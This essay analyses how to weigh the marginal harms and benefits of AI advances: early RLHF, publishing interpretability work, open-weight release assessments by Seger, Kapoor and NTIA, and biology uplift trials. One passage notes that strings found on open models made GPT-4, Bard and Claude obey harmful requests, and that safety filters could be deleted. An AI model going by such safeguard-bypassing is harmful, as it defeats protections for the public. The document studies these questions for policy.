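Suppose a technique like RLHF arrives in January, six months before another team would have introduced it, and product teams and safety researchers start using it immediately. Product teams can credit the early arrival with six months of better chatbots. Critics can blame it for the investment those chatbots bring forward, but not for investment that would have followed from July anyway. Safety researchers can credit it with the experiments they run before July and whatever those experiments let them finish sooner, but not with every later result that uses the technique.

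The long-run effect depends on how much of each head start lasts. Suppose dangerous AI arrives *a* months sooner, and safety work that uses the technique is *g* months ahead of where it would otherwise have been on any given date. When dangerous AI arrives, this work is only *g* − *a* months ahead, because it has had less time. All other preparation, such as legislation or theory that doesn't need the technique, has lost *a* months.

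| Which head starts last | *g* | *a* | Safety work using the technique | Other preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in full | 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Both, for two months | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Mainly the safety researchers' | 6 | 1 | +5 | −1 |
| Mainly the product teams' | 1 | 6 | −5 | −6 |

If the two head starts last equally long, the safety work that uses the technique gains nothing and everything else loses time. The long-run benefit therefore has to outlast the harm to make up for that lost time. Someone who assumes that only the product teams' head start runs out will get the third row by mistake.

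In an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, developers would later make up half to two-thirds of the lost time. At that rate, two or three months of a six-month change would remain. But he was talking about AI development as a whole, and one technique that arrives early speeds up only part of it, so *a* could be much smaller.

The third row could be correct in two ways. First, AI progress has many inputs, and the technique may be a minor one for companies but exactly what safety researchers were waiting for. Christiano's case rests partly on this, since he argues that there are too few safety researchers to contribute much to total progress. Second, the safety work may consist of steps that people have to take in order. Latecomers can't make up for lost time on such work by hiring more people, so starting early gives a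 lasting advantage.

That second possibility can also count against early work. *A note about differential technological development* distinguishes alignment work that many people can do in parallel from work that must be done in sequence, and argues that time will run short for the sequential work. On this view, people who accept some progress in capabilities in return for more progress in alignment are usually gaining parallel work and losing time for sequential work. In the interview, Christiano said that if lost time for alignment were the only harm of faster AI, alignment work could never do net harm. This treats alignment as a single activity, but a technique can help one line of alignment research while taking time from another that extra staff cannot speed up. He accepted that alignment work could do net harm if the world was becoming better prepared in other ways, such as through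 policy, but he thought it substantially reduced the risk of an AI takeover for each year it sped up AI.

For RLHF, *g* was probably well below the full head start, because much of the follow-up research had to wait for larger models. Nobody has measured *a*.

### Publishing interpretability research

Safety researchers could try to extend their head start by keeping results from product teams. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, considers whether to do this for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out, piece by piece, how a neural network computes its answers. Understanding a network better may help people make it safe, and also help them improve it.

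Hobbhahn and Chan found that such work had so far produced very few gains in capability, but they did not conclude that publishing was safe. They thought that findings more useful for alignment were probably also more useful for capabilities, so the lack of harm might only mean that the field was still too weak to help with either. An advocate of publishing therefore can't count the benefits of future work as if it will succeed while estimating its harms from the field's weak record so far. Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that a few decisions will account for most of the impact, so five harmless minor papers are little evidence about the risk of a major one. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work first to a small number of trusted people and organisations.

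That restriction would deliberately make the substitution shares differ, much as OpenAI's partnerships did for GPT-2. The drawback is that fewer people can build on the work. In the discussion, one participant valued famous interpretability papers for drawing researchers into the field. Another replied that the same papers had also inspired people to design better architectures.

The researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed about publishing. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shares results freely among its members but not with anyone else. Neel Nanda preferred to publish, and argued that most work that would be directly harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper pointed out that many interpretability tools make models perform worse. The gross harm from those tools is small, so nobody needs to argue about whether someone else would have built something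 similar.

One case that prompted the debate was H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a language-model architecture whose designers drew on interpretability research. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that H3 would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, but still concluded that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished. A commenter on the case study replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* treats interpretability research's influence on model design as a success, and cites "numerous fundamental improvements" that came from studying attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to each other.

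Publication is one sound reason for unequal discounts. If a company's engineers would have found the same result within a few months and kept it secret, publishing it adds little to what that company can do but gives outside safety researchers something they would otherwise have lacked. The argument fails if the engineers would have published too, or if rival companies also learn from the paper.

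### Safety work that companies would pay for anyway

By 2025 the dispute had widened from RLHF to alignment work in general. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that the main danger of superhuman AI is the destructive power it would give to anyone, whether or not people keep control of the AI. He argued that alignment brings that power closer by making AI more acceptable to customers and governments, and RLHF was his leading example. He called alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to sell their products, and he believed many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made catastrophe more likely.

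But if the market supplies alignment, a researcher who leaves is easy to replace, so each researcher adds little acceleration and little safety. Nielsen's charge is more plausible against alignment researchers as a group, since companies could not easily replace all of them. His advice that individuals work on governance and on defences outside the AI companies is more convincing, because the market undersupplies that work and each person who takes it up adds more.

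*What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a "major role" in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning as a result. Even if that history is right, it doesn't show how much later others would have done the same work. Researchers who now want to speed up only the capabilities that help alignment face the same uncertainty. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* supports that strategy but accepts that its success would probably speed up AI in general and could hurt any safety plan that mainly needs time.

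## Three assessments of releasing model weights, 2023–2024

By late 2023, Meta and Stability AI were publishing the weights of large models, OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping theirs private, and governments were considering rules for both. Within a year, three groups assessed whether developers should publish weights, the question OpenAI had faced over GPT-2. A team led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI warned that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. A team led by researchers at Princeton and Stanford found that most claims about the dangers of open models lacked good evidence. The US government decided not to restrict open weights for the time being. The groups disagreed partly because they compared the harms and benefits with different baselines.

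### Seger and colleagues: other ways to get the benefits

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) considered models that do a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as people or better. By "open-source" they meant that anyone can download at least the weights and the code that defines the model's structure. They argued that some models likely to appear soon might be too risky to open-source, but they did not claim this of any existing model.

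They advised developers to consider, before publishing a model, how people might misuse it and how far other arrangements could provide the benefits of openness. Taken literally, this advice subtracts the benefits available by other means but counts the harms in full, though their detailed argument treats the two more evenly.

For harms, the assessments mostly compare publication with structured access, in which a developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an interface it can monitor. Publication adds risk in several ways. Users can remove safety filters, which in the image generator Stable Diffusion meant deleting one line of code, and can train the model further on harmful material without anyone inspecting it. They can also study the weights to find attacks on other models. Researchers working with the open models Vicuna and Llama 2 found strings of characters that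 also made GPT-4, Bard and Claude obey harmful requests. The developer cannot withdraw the model if the harm turns out worse than expected. These are all real differences between open and closed release, so they count toward the marginal risk.

Seger and colleagues' catalogue of possible misuse is weaker evidence about openness. For biological and chemical weapons, they cite tests of GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models. In one test, someone used GPT-4 to find the formula of a new, unpatented molecule and ordered it to their house. Tests like this show what a capable model can do, but not how much harm publishing its weights would add. Seger and colleagues note that people can also misuse a closed model that lacks effective restrictions.

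They treat the benefits under three headings, and under each they ask how much openness would really help and what else could do the same job:

- Outside testing. Developers could give auditors private access to the weights, hire independent testers, or pay the public for reports of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI tried the last of these with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed.
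- Faster progress. Openness helps most with finding new uses for a model. It does less to advance the most capable models, because training one cost $10–100 million. Interpretability research needs nearly full access to a model, but its methods were still too immature for the largest ones, so opening those would have helped little.
- Wider control over AI. Open models let more people shape how AI develops, but the original company can absorb their improvements and hire the people who made them. Citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and regulation could spread control in other ways.

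Harms and benefits are both compared mainly with structured access, so their baselines match to that extent. They stop matching when other developers' models are considered. Seger and colleagues repeat Shevlane and Dafoe's question about counterfactual possession, but do not work through it for any particular harm. They do report that a model equal to GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in June 2020 and, in theory, $450,000 by September 2022. They cite falling costs as a reason that a lack of computing power will not hold back misuse for long. Falling costs also mean that if one developer withholds a model, others can soon build its equal, which reduces both the harm and the benefit of publishing it.

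They also treat the cost of computing power differently for benefits and harms. They discount the research benefits because few outsiders can afford to run or improve the largest models. They accept that this also limits misuse, but give reasons not to rely on it. Training the largest Llama 2 model cost perhaps $1.7–3.4 million, while running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt, and an attacker might need only a few answers to find one critical flaw. This is a fair reason to discount some harms less, but many benefits are just as cheap to obtain, such as when a clinic uses a model to summarise its notes.

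The larger difficulty is that some of the alternatives did not exist. Seger and colleagues hoped that developers would build interfaces that let researchers do nearly everything they could do with the weights, but said this had not yet been fully realised. They also warned that developers might favour friendly researchers or steer research through the permissions they grant. The baseline should not include benefits that a company could provide but won't.

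Suppose a developer has three options, each scored against keeping the model entirely private:

| Option | Good | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Generous structured access | 45 | 10 | +35 |
| Ordinary commercial access | 20 | 10 | +10 |

A developer that can choose freely should offer generous access, since publication would add 15 points of benefit but 30 of harm. But if a government bans publication, companies may offer only ordinary access, which is 10 points worse than publication. Both comparisons use matched baselines, but they give different answers because the government doesn't choose what access companies offer instead of publication.

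This is also the best defence of Seger and colleagues. They were writing mainly for developers, who can choose to give generous access, and they asked governments to ensure that companies give auditors enough access. They were concerned with models more capable than those already available, so at release there would be few substitutes to include in the baseline. Because a developer can publish a model later but cannot take it back, it makes sense to try the reversible options first. The defence weakens as other developers publish comparable models.

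### Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues: six steps for harms

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues began with five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Open models are available to more people, and users can modify them more freely and run them on their own hardware. Developers cannot withdraw them, or see or control how people use them. Several of these properties produce both benefits and harms. For example, people can modify a model to work in a language its developer neglected, but they can also remove its safeguards.

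They applied their six steps for assessing misuse to the automated search for software flaws and to fake sexual images of real people made without consent.

1. Identify the threat. The assessor describes the misuse, how people would carry it out, and who they are. People who look for software flaws range from lone hackers to governments. People who make the images are mostly individuals, acting alone or in online groups, and they target people they know as well as public figures.
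2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers had used automated tools for years, including the free program Metasploit. People had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with earlier techniques.
3. Establish the existing defences without open models. Organisations protect software in layers, search it for flaws themselves, and reward outsiders who report them. A non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.
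4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had used open models to find software flaws. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell a criminal's search from a defender's. With images, the evidence was clear. Users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and pass it on to people with no technical skill, and victims had already suffered.
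5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defenders could use language models to test software more thoroughly. The image models ran on ordinary laptops and phones, so nobody could stop them from spreading, although platforms could act against versions made specially for abuse.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The reassuring answer about software assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

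Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for the images. The first conclusion applied to the models of early 2024 and could go out of date if the assumptions in step 6 stop holding. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. One of the six was the discussion of malware by Seger and colleagues, who had not compared open models with information on the internet or with closed models whose safeguards users had bypassed.

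The steps can use more than one baseline. Kapoor and colleagues suggest also comparing open release with release through an interface, and warn against assuming that closed models are safe. Their default baseline is demanding, though, because they do not count a harm against open models if a search engine, an old program or a closed model already allows it. For example, they cite two studies of biological weapons which found that language models gave people little beyond what the internet already gave them.

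Kapoor and colleagues do not apply the six steps to the benefits. They compare the benefits with those of closed models, often carefully, but seldom with those of older technology or of open models that people already have.

They compare innovation more thoroughly than any other benefit. Companies can fine-tune an open model on private data without sending the data to anyone. Some closed models also allow fine-tuning, but with more restrictions and at greater cost. But developers of closed models can learn from their users' requests and feedback, which open developers generally don't see.

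On competition, they estimate that Llama 2 would have cost about $6 million to train at February 2024 prices. A start-up that downloads it avoids that expense but still depends on the few companies that supply chips and computing power. They say the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. Some of those benefits may never appear if businesses choose a model for its quality rather than its openness.

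On transparency, they argue that outsiders can examine open weights in ways that a closed model does not allow, but add that weights alone reveal nothing certain about the training data. They also list research that open models made possible, including an interpretability study of GPT-2 small, which had been publicly available since February 2019. That study is a good argument for having open models, but it does not show that releasing another would add much. The same reasoning applies to harm, since abusers who already have a good open image model gain little from a second one of the same quality.

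The older baseline affects distributed power most strangely. Developers of closed models decide alone what their models may say, and open weights let other people decide differently. This is a benefit compared with a world in which every model is closed. Most of it disappears compared with a world that has search engines but no such models, because nobody there holds this power over models. Open models can also reduce the risk that many products fail together because they depend on one model, but older technology did not create that dependence.

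Suppose criminals could do 50 points of harm with a new open model, 40 with a closed one and 45 with older tools. The open model adds 5 points of harm compared with the best substitute, the older tools. Suppose honest users could get 50 points of benefit from the new model, 30 from a closed one and 45 from open models they already have. If the benefits are compared only with those of closed models, the new model adds 20 points and appears to do a net 15 points of good. If they are also compared with the best substitute, the existing open models, it adds 5 points of benefit and the net effect is zero.

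Kapoor and colleagues also ask for stronger evidence of harms than of benefits. They call the benefits "significant" while describing them as partly theoretical, but treat a marginal risk as unproven until someone has shown it. People who think the state should have to justify restrictions will accept this difference. But a rule about who has to prove what does not make an unmeasured benefit larger than an unmeasured harm.

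Their strongest defence is that they never subtracted the risks from the benefits. They say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, since it has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk and ignores what is lost by not releasing one. They designed it because researchers had blamed open models for dangers without checking what people could already do without them. A mismatch arises only if someone combines their marginal risks and their list of benefits in one calculation.

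The steps would work just as well for a benefit. Suppose a hospital wants to summarise patients' notes on its own machines. An assessor would describe the task and the staff who do it, find out what software and models they already have, and list existing ways to meet the same need, such as a closed model under a strict privacy contract. The assessor would then look for evidence that the new model does better, ask how soon the alternatives could catch up, and state what remains uncertain.

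### NTIA: one definition, applied unevenly

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA collected 332 public comments and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on 30 July 2024. The report covered general-purpose models that have at least 10 billion parameters and could threaten security or public safety.

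The definition in NTIA's *Background* chapter is the most complete of the three assessments. A risk or benefit of open weights counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater than it would be with closed models of the same kind.
- It is greater than it would be with other technology, such as search engines, or with smaller AI models.
- It comes from future open models and goes beyond what people can do with weights that are already public.

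NTIA says the last condition is most relevant to policies that would restrict weights. It applies all three conditions to both risks and benefits.

NTIA does not maintain this symmetry throughout. In its executive summary, it tells readers to understand the risks as marginal but does not repeat this for the benefits. It also reports that commenters generally supported a marginal analysis of both. But in the 17 comments it quotes as evidence, from companies, universities and campaign groups, "marginal" describes only risks.

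NTIA applied the definition in its chapters on public safety and competition. In the *Public Safety* chapter, it used a strict comparison for harms. It judged that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, helped people with biological or chemical weapons more than the internet did. For cyberattacks, it noted that criminals could already find closed models and free tools such as Metasploit online, and might not bother to change their methods. It concluded that the marginal risk was uncertain.

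NTIA is less strict with the benefits in that chapter, although it does compare them with closed models on data privacy and cautions that many developers do their most effective work on cyber defence internally. One of its examples is SecurityBERT, a system for detecting cyber threats adapted from an open model. But the original BERT models have at most 340 million parameters, far below the report's threshold of 10 billion. Under NTIA's second condition, a benefit that a small model can already provide is not a marginal benefit of large ones.

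Metasploit is an even clearer case. NTIA says such tools play a critical role in adversary emulation, in which defenders imitate real attackers to test their own systems. It cites their free availability as a reason to doubt that open models would help attackers much. A few paragraphs later, it lists adversary emulation among the reasons defenders need access to models with offensive abilities, without subtracting what Metasploit already gives them. Models may well improve on Metasploit, but attackers would benefit from that improvement too.

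Neither the benefits nor the harms meet the third condition. NTIA cites research on RLHF with Llama 2 as a benefit, and a report that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details as a harm. Both involve weights that were already public, so neither shows what a future release would add. NTIA admits that this is a general problem, because researchers can study only models that exist.

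NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* chapter treats benefits more strictly than harms. It credits open weights with letting start-ups build products without paying a model developer or fearing that the developer will cut them off. But it considers open weights unlikely to change who builds the most advanced models, because Meta expected to have 350,000 of a leading type of AI chip by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. It also says the net benefit to research might be small without training data and computing power.

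The main harm in this chapter is that large companies might publish weights to strengthen their own position. They could set the standard that others build on, benefit from unpaid improvements, and give a false impression of a competitive market. But NTIA also warns that companies could concentrate economic power by keeping their best models closed. The marginal risk of open weights is therefore only the difference between the two cases, and NTIA does not establish whether open weights increase or reduce concentration. The harms here lack a clear baseline, which is the reverse of the public safety chapter.

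NTIA did not calculate a net effect from these chapters. *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* poses matched questions, such as whether open weights strengthen cyberattacks more than they advance research on defence, and says models are changing too quickly for anyone to answer them. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers restricting weights, promoting openness, or monitoring while preparing to act. It recommends monitoring, with no restrictions for now.

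The monitoring would include the delay between a new capability in closed models and the same capability in open ones. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* quotes commenters who disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI said that Llama 2 had rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight months. A longer delay gives society more time to prepare for a capability before anyone can download it, but it also makes people who need open weights wait longer.

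NTIA observes that if other countries capable of building such models leave weights unrestricted, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. This lowers the marginal harm of publishing weights in America, but also the marginal benefit, since American start-ups and researchers could download the foreign models unless the law forbade it.

The case for NTIA's approach is that its recommendation did not depend on the uneven chapters. When close substitutes exist, a small error in the substitution shares can change the sign of the net effect, so NTIA was reasonable not to calculate it. A decision was still needed, and leaving weights unrestricted had consequences too. NTIA accepted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had released the models. Waiting for evidence therefore does little damage if the next release adds little harm, but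 a great deal if it adds serious harm that nobody can reverse.

| Assessment | Harms compared with | Benefits compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues | Mainly structured access | Structured access and other policies, some of them only proposals |
| *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* | Closed models and older technology | Mainly closed models |
| NTIA, definition | Closed models, other technology and smaller models, weights already public | The same |
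| NTIA, public safety | Closed models, the internet, free hacking tools | Mainly closed models |
| NTIA, competition | No clear baseline | Closed models, with limits for scarce computing power and data |

### How guidance in 2026 handles the two sides

In their 2026 open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh added risk against added benefit, but give much more guidance on risk. All six stages of the framework concern risk, while the benefits are listed separately. Tse and colleagues say that even for risk, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

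Tse and colleagues' method for measuring added risk is better than any in the assessments of 2023 and 2024. Developers should test the most dangerous version of a model that a skilled team could produce after release, not the version with its safeguards intact. Tse and colleagues cite researchers who adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse, then compared the results with other open and closed models. A matched assessment would measure benefits the same way. A security team or a hospital would adapt the model as well as it could for its own work, and the developer would compare the result with the best versions of models already available.

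They leave loss of control over AI out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This comparison with closed release is NTIA's first condition, and it is sensible. Applying it to the benefits they list would make some of those benefits smaller. For example, they credit open weights with reducing the money and time that developers need to build applications, but a company that uses a closed model through its interface also avoids training its own.

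The choice of baseline also affects how much testing they recommend. They ask for the most intensive checks when an open model exceeds the best closed models, standard checks when it equals them, and lighter ones when it is well below. Yet they argue that an open model is more dangerous than a closed one of equal ability, because nobody can monitor its users or keep its safeguards in place. If so, the best closed model is a poor guide to what criminals can already do. An open model could be well behind the closed ones and still be far ahead of anything that people can download. Releasing it would then add a lot of harm, and a lot of benefit for those who need to run a model themselves, but under the framework it would get only light checks.

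Tse and colleagues cite the second International AI Safety Report for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk of releasing weights. That wording applies "additional" only to the risk. If "benefits" means everything people do with open models, the comparison wrongly sets total benefits against additional risk, as Databricks did in its comment to NTIA. If it means only what openness adds, the comparison is sound, and whether the benefits outweigh the risk depends on the model.

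Because small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases, they also advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Such a review needs an earlier baseline, the world before the first release in the series, and must measure benefits from that baseline too. Ten releases that each add a little harm may also each add a little benefit. The overall balance can still differ from the balance for each release, because some harms become possible only when several small gains in ability combine, while a benefit such as private use in a hospital may have arrived in full with the first good model.

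One alternative that Seger and colleagues proposed is now in use. The Chinese developer Z.ai, whose staff helped write the framework, let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights. Tse and colleagues say that such arrangements preserve many of the benefits of openness without the full risk. A developer that has tried one can record what its partners managed to do, what they needed the weights for, and who had to wait for access. It can then rely less on guesswork when estimating what publication would add.

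## Biology trials: harm measured against a control group

Some of the best evidence on what models add comes from biology, where researchers run uplift trials, which use the same design as drug trials. They randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use a model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled, so if their results differ by more than chance can explain, the model caused the difference.

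The control group, which has the internet but not the model, provides the baseline. If a fraction p₀ of the control group and a fraction p₁ of the model users succeed, the uplift can be stated as the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁/p₀. The inverse ratio, p₀/p₁, is a substitution share, the part of the model users' success they would have had with the internet alone. If 40% succeed without the model and 50% with it, the share is 0.8.

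### The first studies

An influential early exercise had no control group. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), non-scientist students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and explained how people might obtain them, even without laboratory skills. The paper concluded that language models would make such agents widely accessible as soon as somebody credibly identified them. Without a second group using only a search engine, the exercise can't show how much time the chatbots saved.

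In January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a study in which 36 people planned biological attacks on paper. The control group used only the internet, and the others also used one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than the control group's and plans made with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the result is weak evidence about models with their safeguards removed.

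OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant. Both studies tested what people could write down, which may not reliably predict what they could do in a laboratory.

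### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices on practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants could not ask other people for help, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

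Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Each is ordinary laboratory work, but together they resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the middle three tasks. Four people with models completed all three, as did five people without them.

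| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Substitution share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 0.70 |

A share above 1 means that people did worse with the models. For the core tasks, though, the 95% confidence interval on the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with models raising it more than two and a half times. The difference in growing cells was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended regularly (P = 0.025). No other single task showed a significant difference.

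The estimate for a typical task comes from a statistical model that pools all five tasks. Hong and colleagues built it after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate's 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, and the statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all. People who had AI models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger proportion of the group with AI models completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, calls this a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

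The trial was too small for how hard the tasks turned out to be. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core tasks, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image to one, and those who used models more did no better at growing cells. One of the trial's senior authors warns, in an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that such trials measure a model's ability combined with its users' skill in drawing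 on it. They could therefore underestimate what people will manage with more practice or better tools.

### What the null result implies about benefits

The essay reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of biological risk somewhat. The participants did harmless tasks that students do when they start in a molecular biology laboratory, so the trial is direct evidence about honest beginners and only indirect evidence about attackers. Applying the result to attackers requires assuming that ordinary tasks are a good stand-in for dangerous ones. Anyone who lowers their risk estimate on that basis should also lower their estimate of some benefits, because a model that adds little for a would-be attacker also adds little for a student doing the same work.

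A developer therefore can't cite the trial to show that its model is harmless when amateurs use it and then credit the same model with teaching thousands of amateurs to do laboratory work. The trial also doesn't show that either effect is zero. If the true ratio for a typical task is 1.42, 70% of the successes, whether harmful or beneficial, would have happened with the internet alone, but if it is 2.62, only 38% would have.

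Taking harms from one trial and benefits from another can also create a mismatch. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems solved on a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), a substitution share of about 0.24. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. An advocate of release could take the harms from the laboratory trial and the benefits from this one, and an opponent could do the reverse. But a student analysing data and an attacker drawing up a plan both work at a computer, and both eventually need the laboratory. For both harms and benefits, the fair comparison uses the computer result for computer work and the laboratory result for laboratory work.

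Even a large uplift in a trial does not imply an equally large increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles to causing one. Benefits also depend on more than laboratory skill, so a student who succeeds five times as often at growing cells will not discover five times as many medicines.

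### When the inference fails

The inference from attackers to honest users assumes that the two groups have similar skills. Trained people do most useful biology, and they may gain from a model that doesn't help a novice. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because an expert can ask a precise question and recognise a wrong answer. If so, a trial could find no effect on novices even if the model greatly benefits medical research.

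There is some evidence that experts do gain. Anthropic described one trial in its April 2026 system card, a report on a developer's tests of a model, for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology task. Those with the model wrote significantly better plans than those with only the internet, although nobody produced a complete one. In its June card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that people with more expertise benefited more from the model on scientific tasks. Experts had also gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial.

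By contrast, several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may miss errors outside their own field. Non-experts working on chemical risks with Mythos 5 also did significantly better than an internet-only control group.

If experts do gain more than novices, the total benefit could be much larger than a trial of novices suggests, because honest biologists far outnumber malicious ones. This doesn't automatically favour release, because a malicious expert would gain too and starts much closer to success. The novice trial therefore can't support a low estimate of harm from all attackers. The essay published by METR argues that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and that trials with teams of experts are essential but much harder to run.

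The two groups also differ in whom they can ask for help. The trial cut its participants off from human help, which reasonably imitates the conditions of someone working in secret. Most students can ask a supervisor, so their baseline is better than the internet alone, and the model's marginal benefit to them may be smaller than the trial implies. A student with no access to a good teacher is closer to the trial's conditions and could gain more.

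Getting two-thirds of the way through a procedure teaches a student something but does not give an attacker a weapon. A model that helps people through the intermediate steps but not to the end, which is roughly what Hong and colleagues found, could therefore do more good than harm. This advantage may not last, because people who reach the later steps are also more likely to finish if they have more time.

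Finally, the trials mostly test models without safeguards, while ordinary customers get models with them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If the vetting works, approved researchers get close to the uplift measured in a trial and attackers get less. An undergraduate also gets less if the safeguards block an innocent question.

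### Benefits seldom get a control group

A few trials have measured useful work against a control group. In 2025 Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to produce a precursor of insulin, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model. They saw some sign of uplift but no significant difference. Although they set out to study risk, they chose a benign medical task. In a 2024 trial of diagnosis, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors either their usual reference sources or the same sources plus GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 working alone scored higher than either group.

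Developers' own claims about benefits in biology usually rest on weaker evidence than a controlled trial. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an imaginary engineered disease of rice. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists and three were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. But every team had the model, so the exercise compared generalists with specialists and had no control group working without AI. The time saved is therefore based on the graders' estimate, not a measurement.

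Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September with five teams, again all with the model. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), quoting the system card, reports that in two new exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They may well be right, but the laboratory trial showed that people's impressions of how much a model helps are unreliable. Over its eight weeks, the participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those who had one became less convinced.

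OpenAI has studied whether a model can improve a standard method of joining pieces of DNA, which is a different kind of benefit. Such a study can show that a model is useful to science. Measuring the model's marginal benefit would also require knowing what scientists looking for improvements would have found without it.

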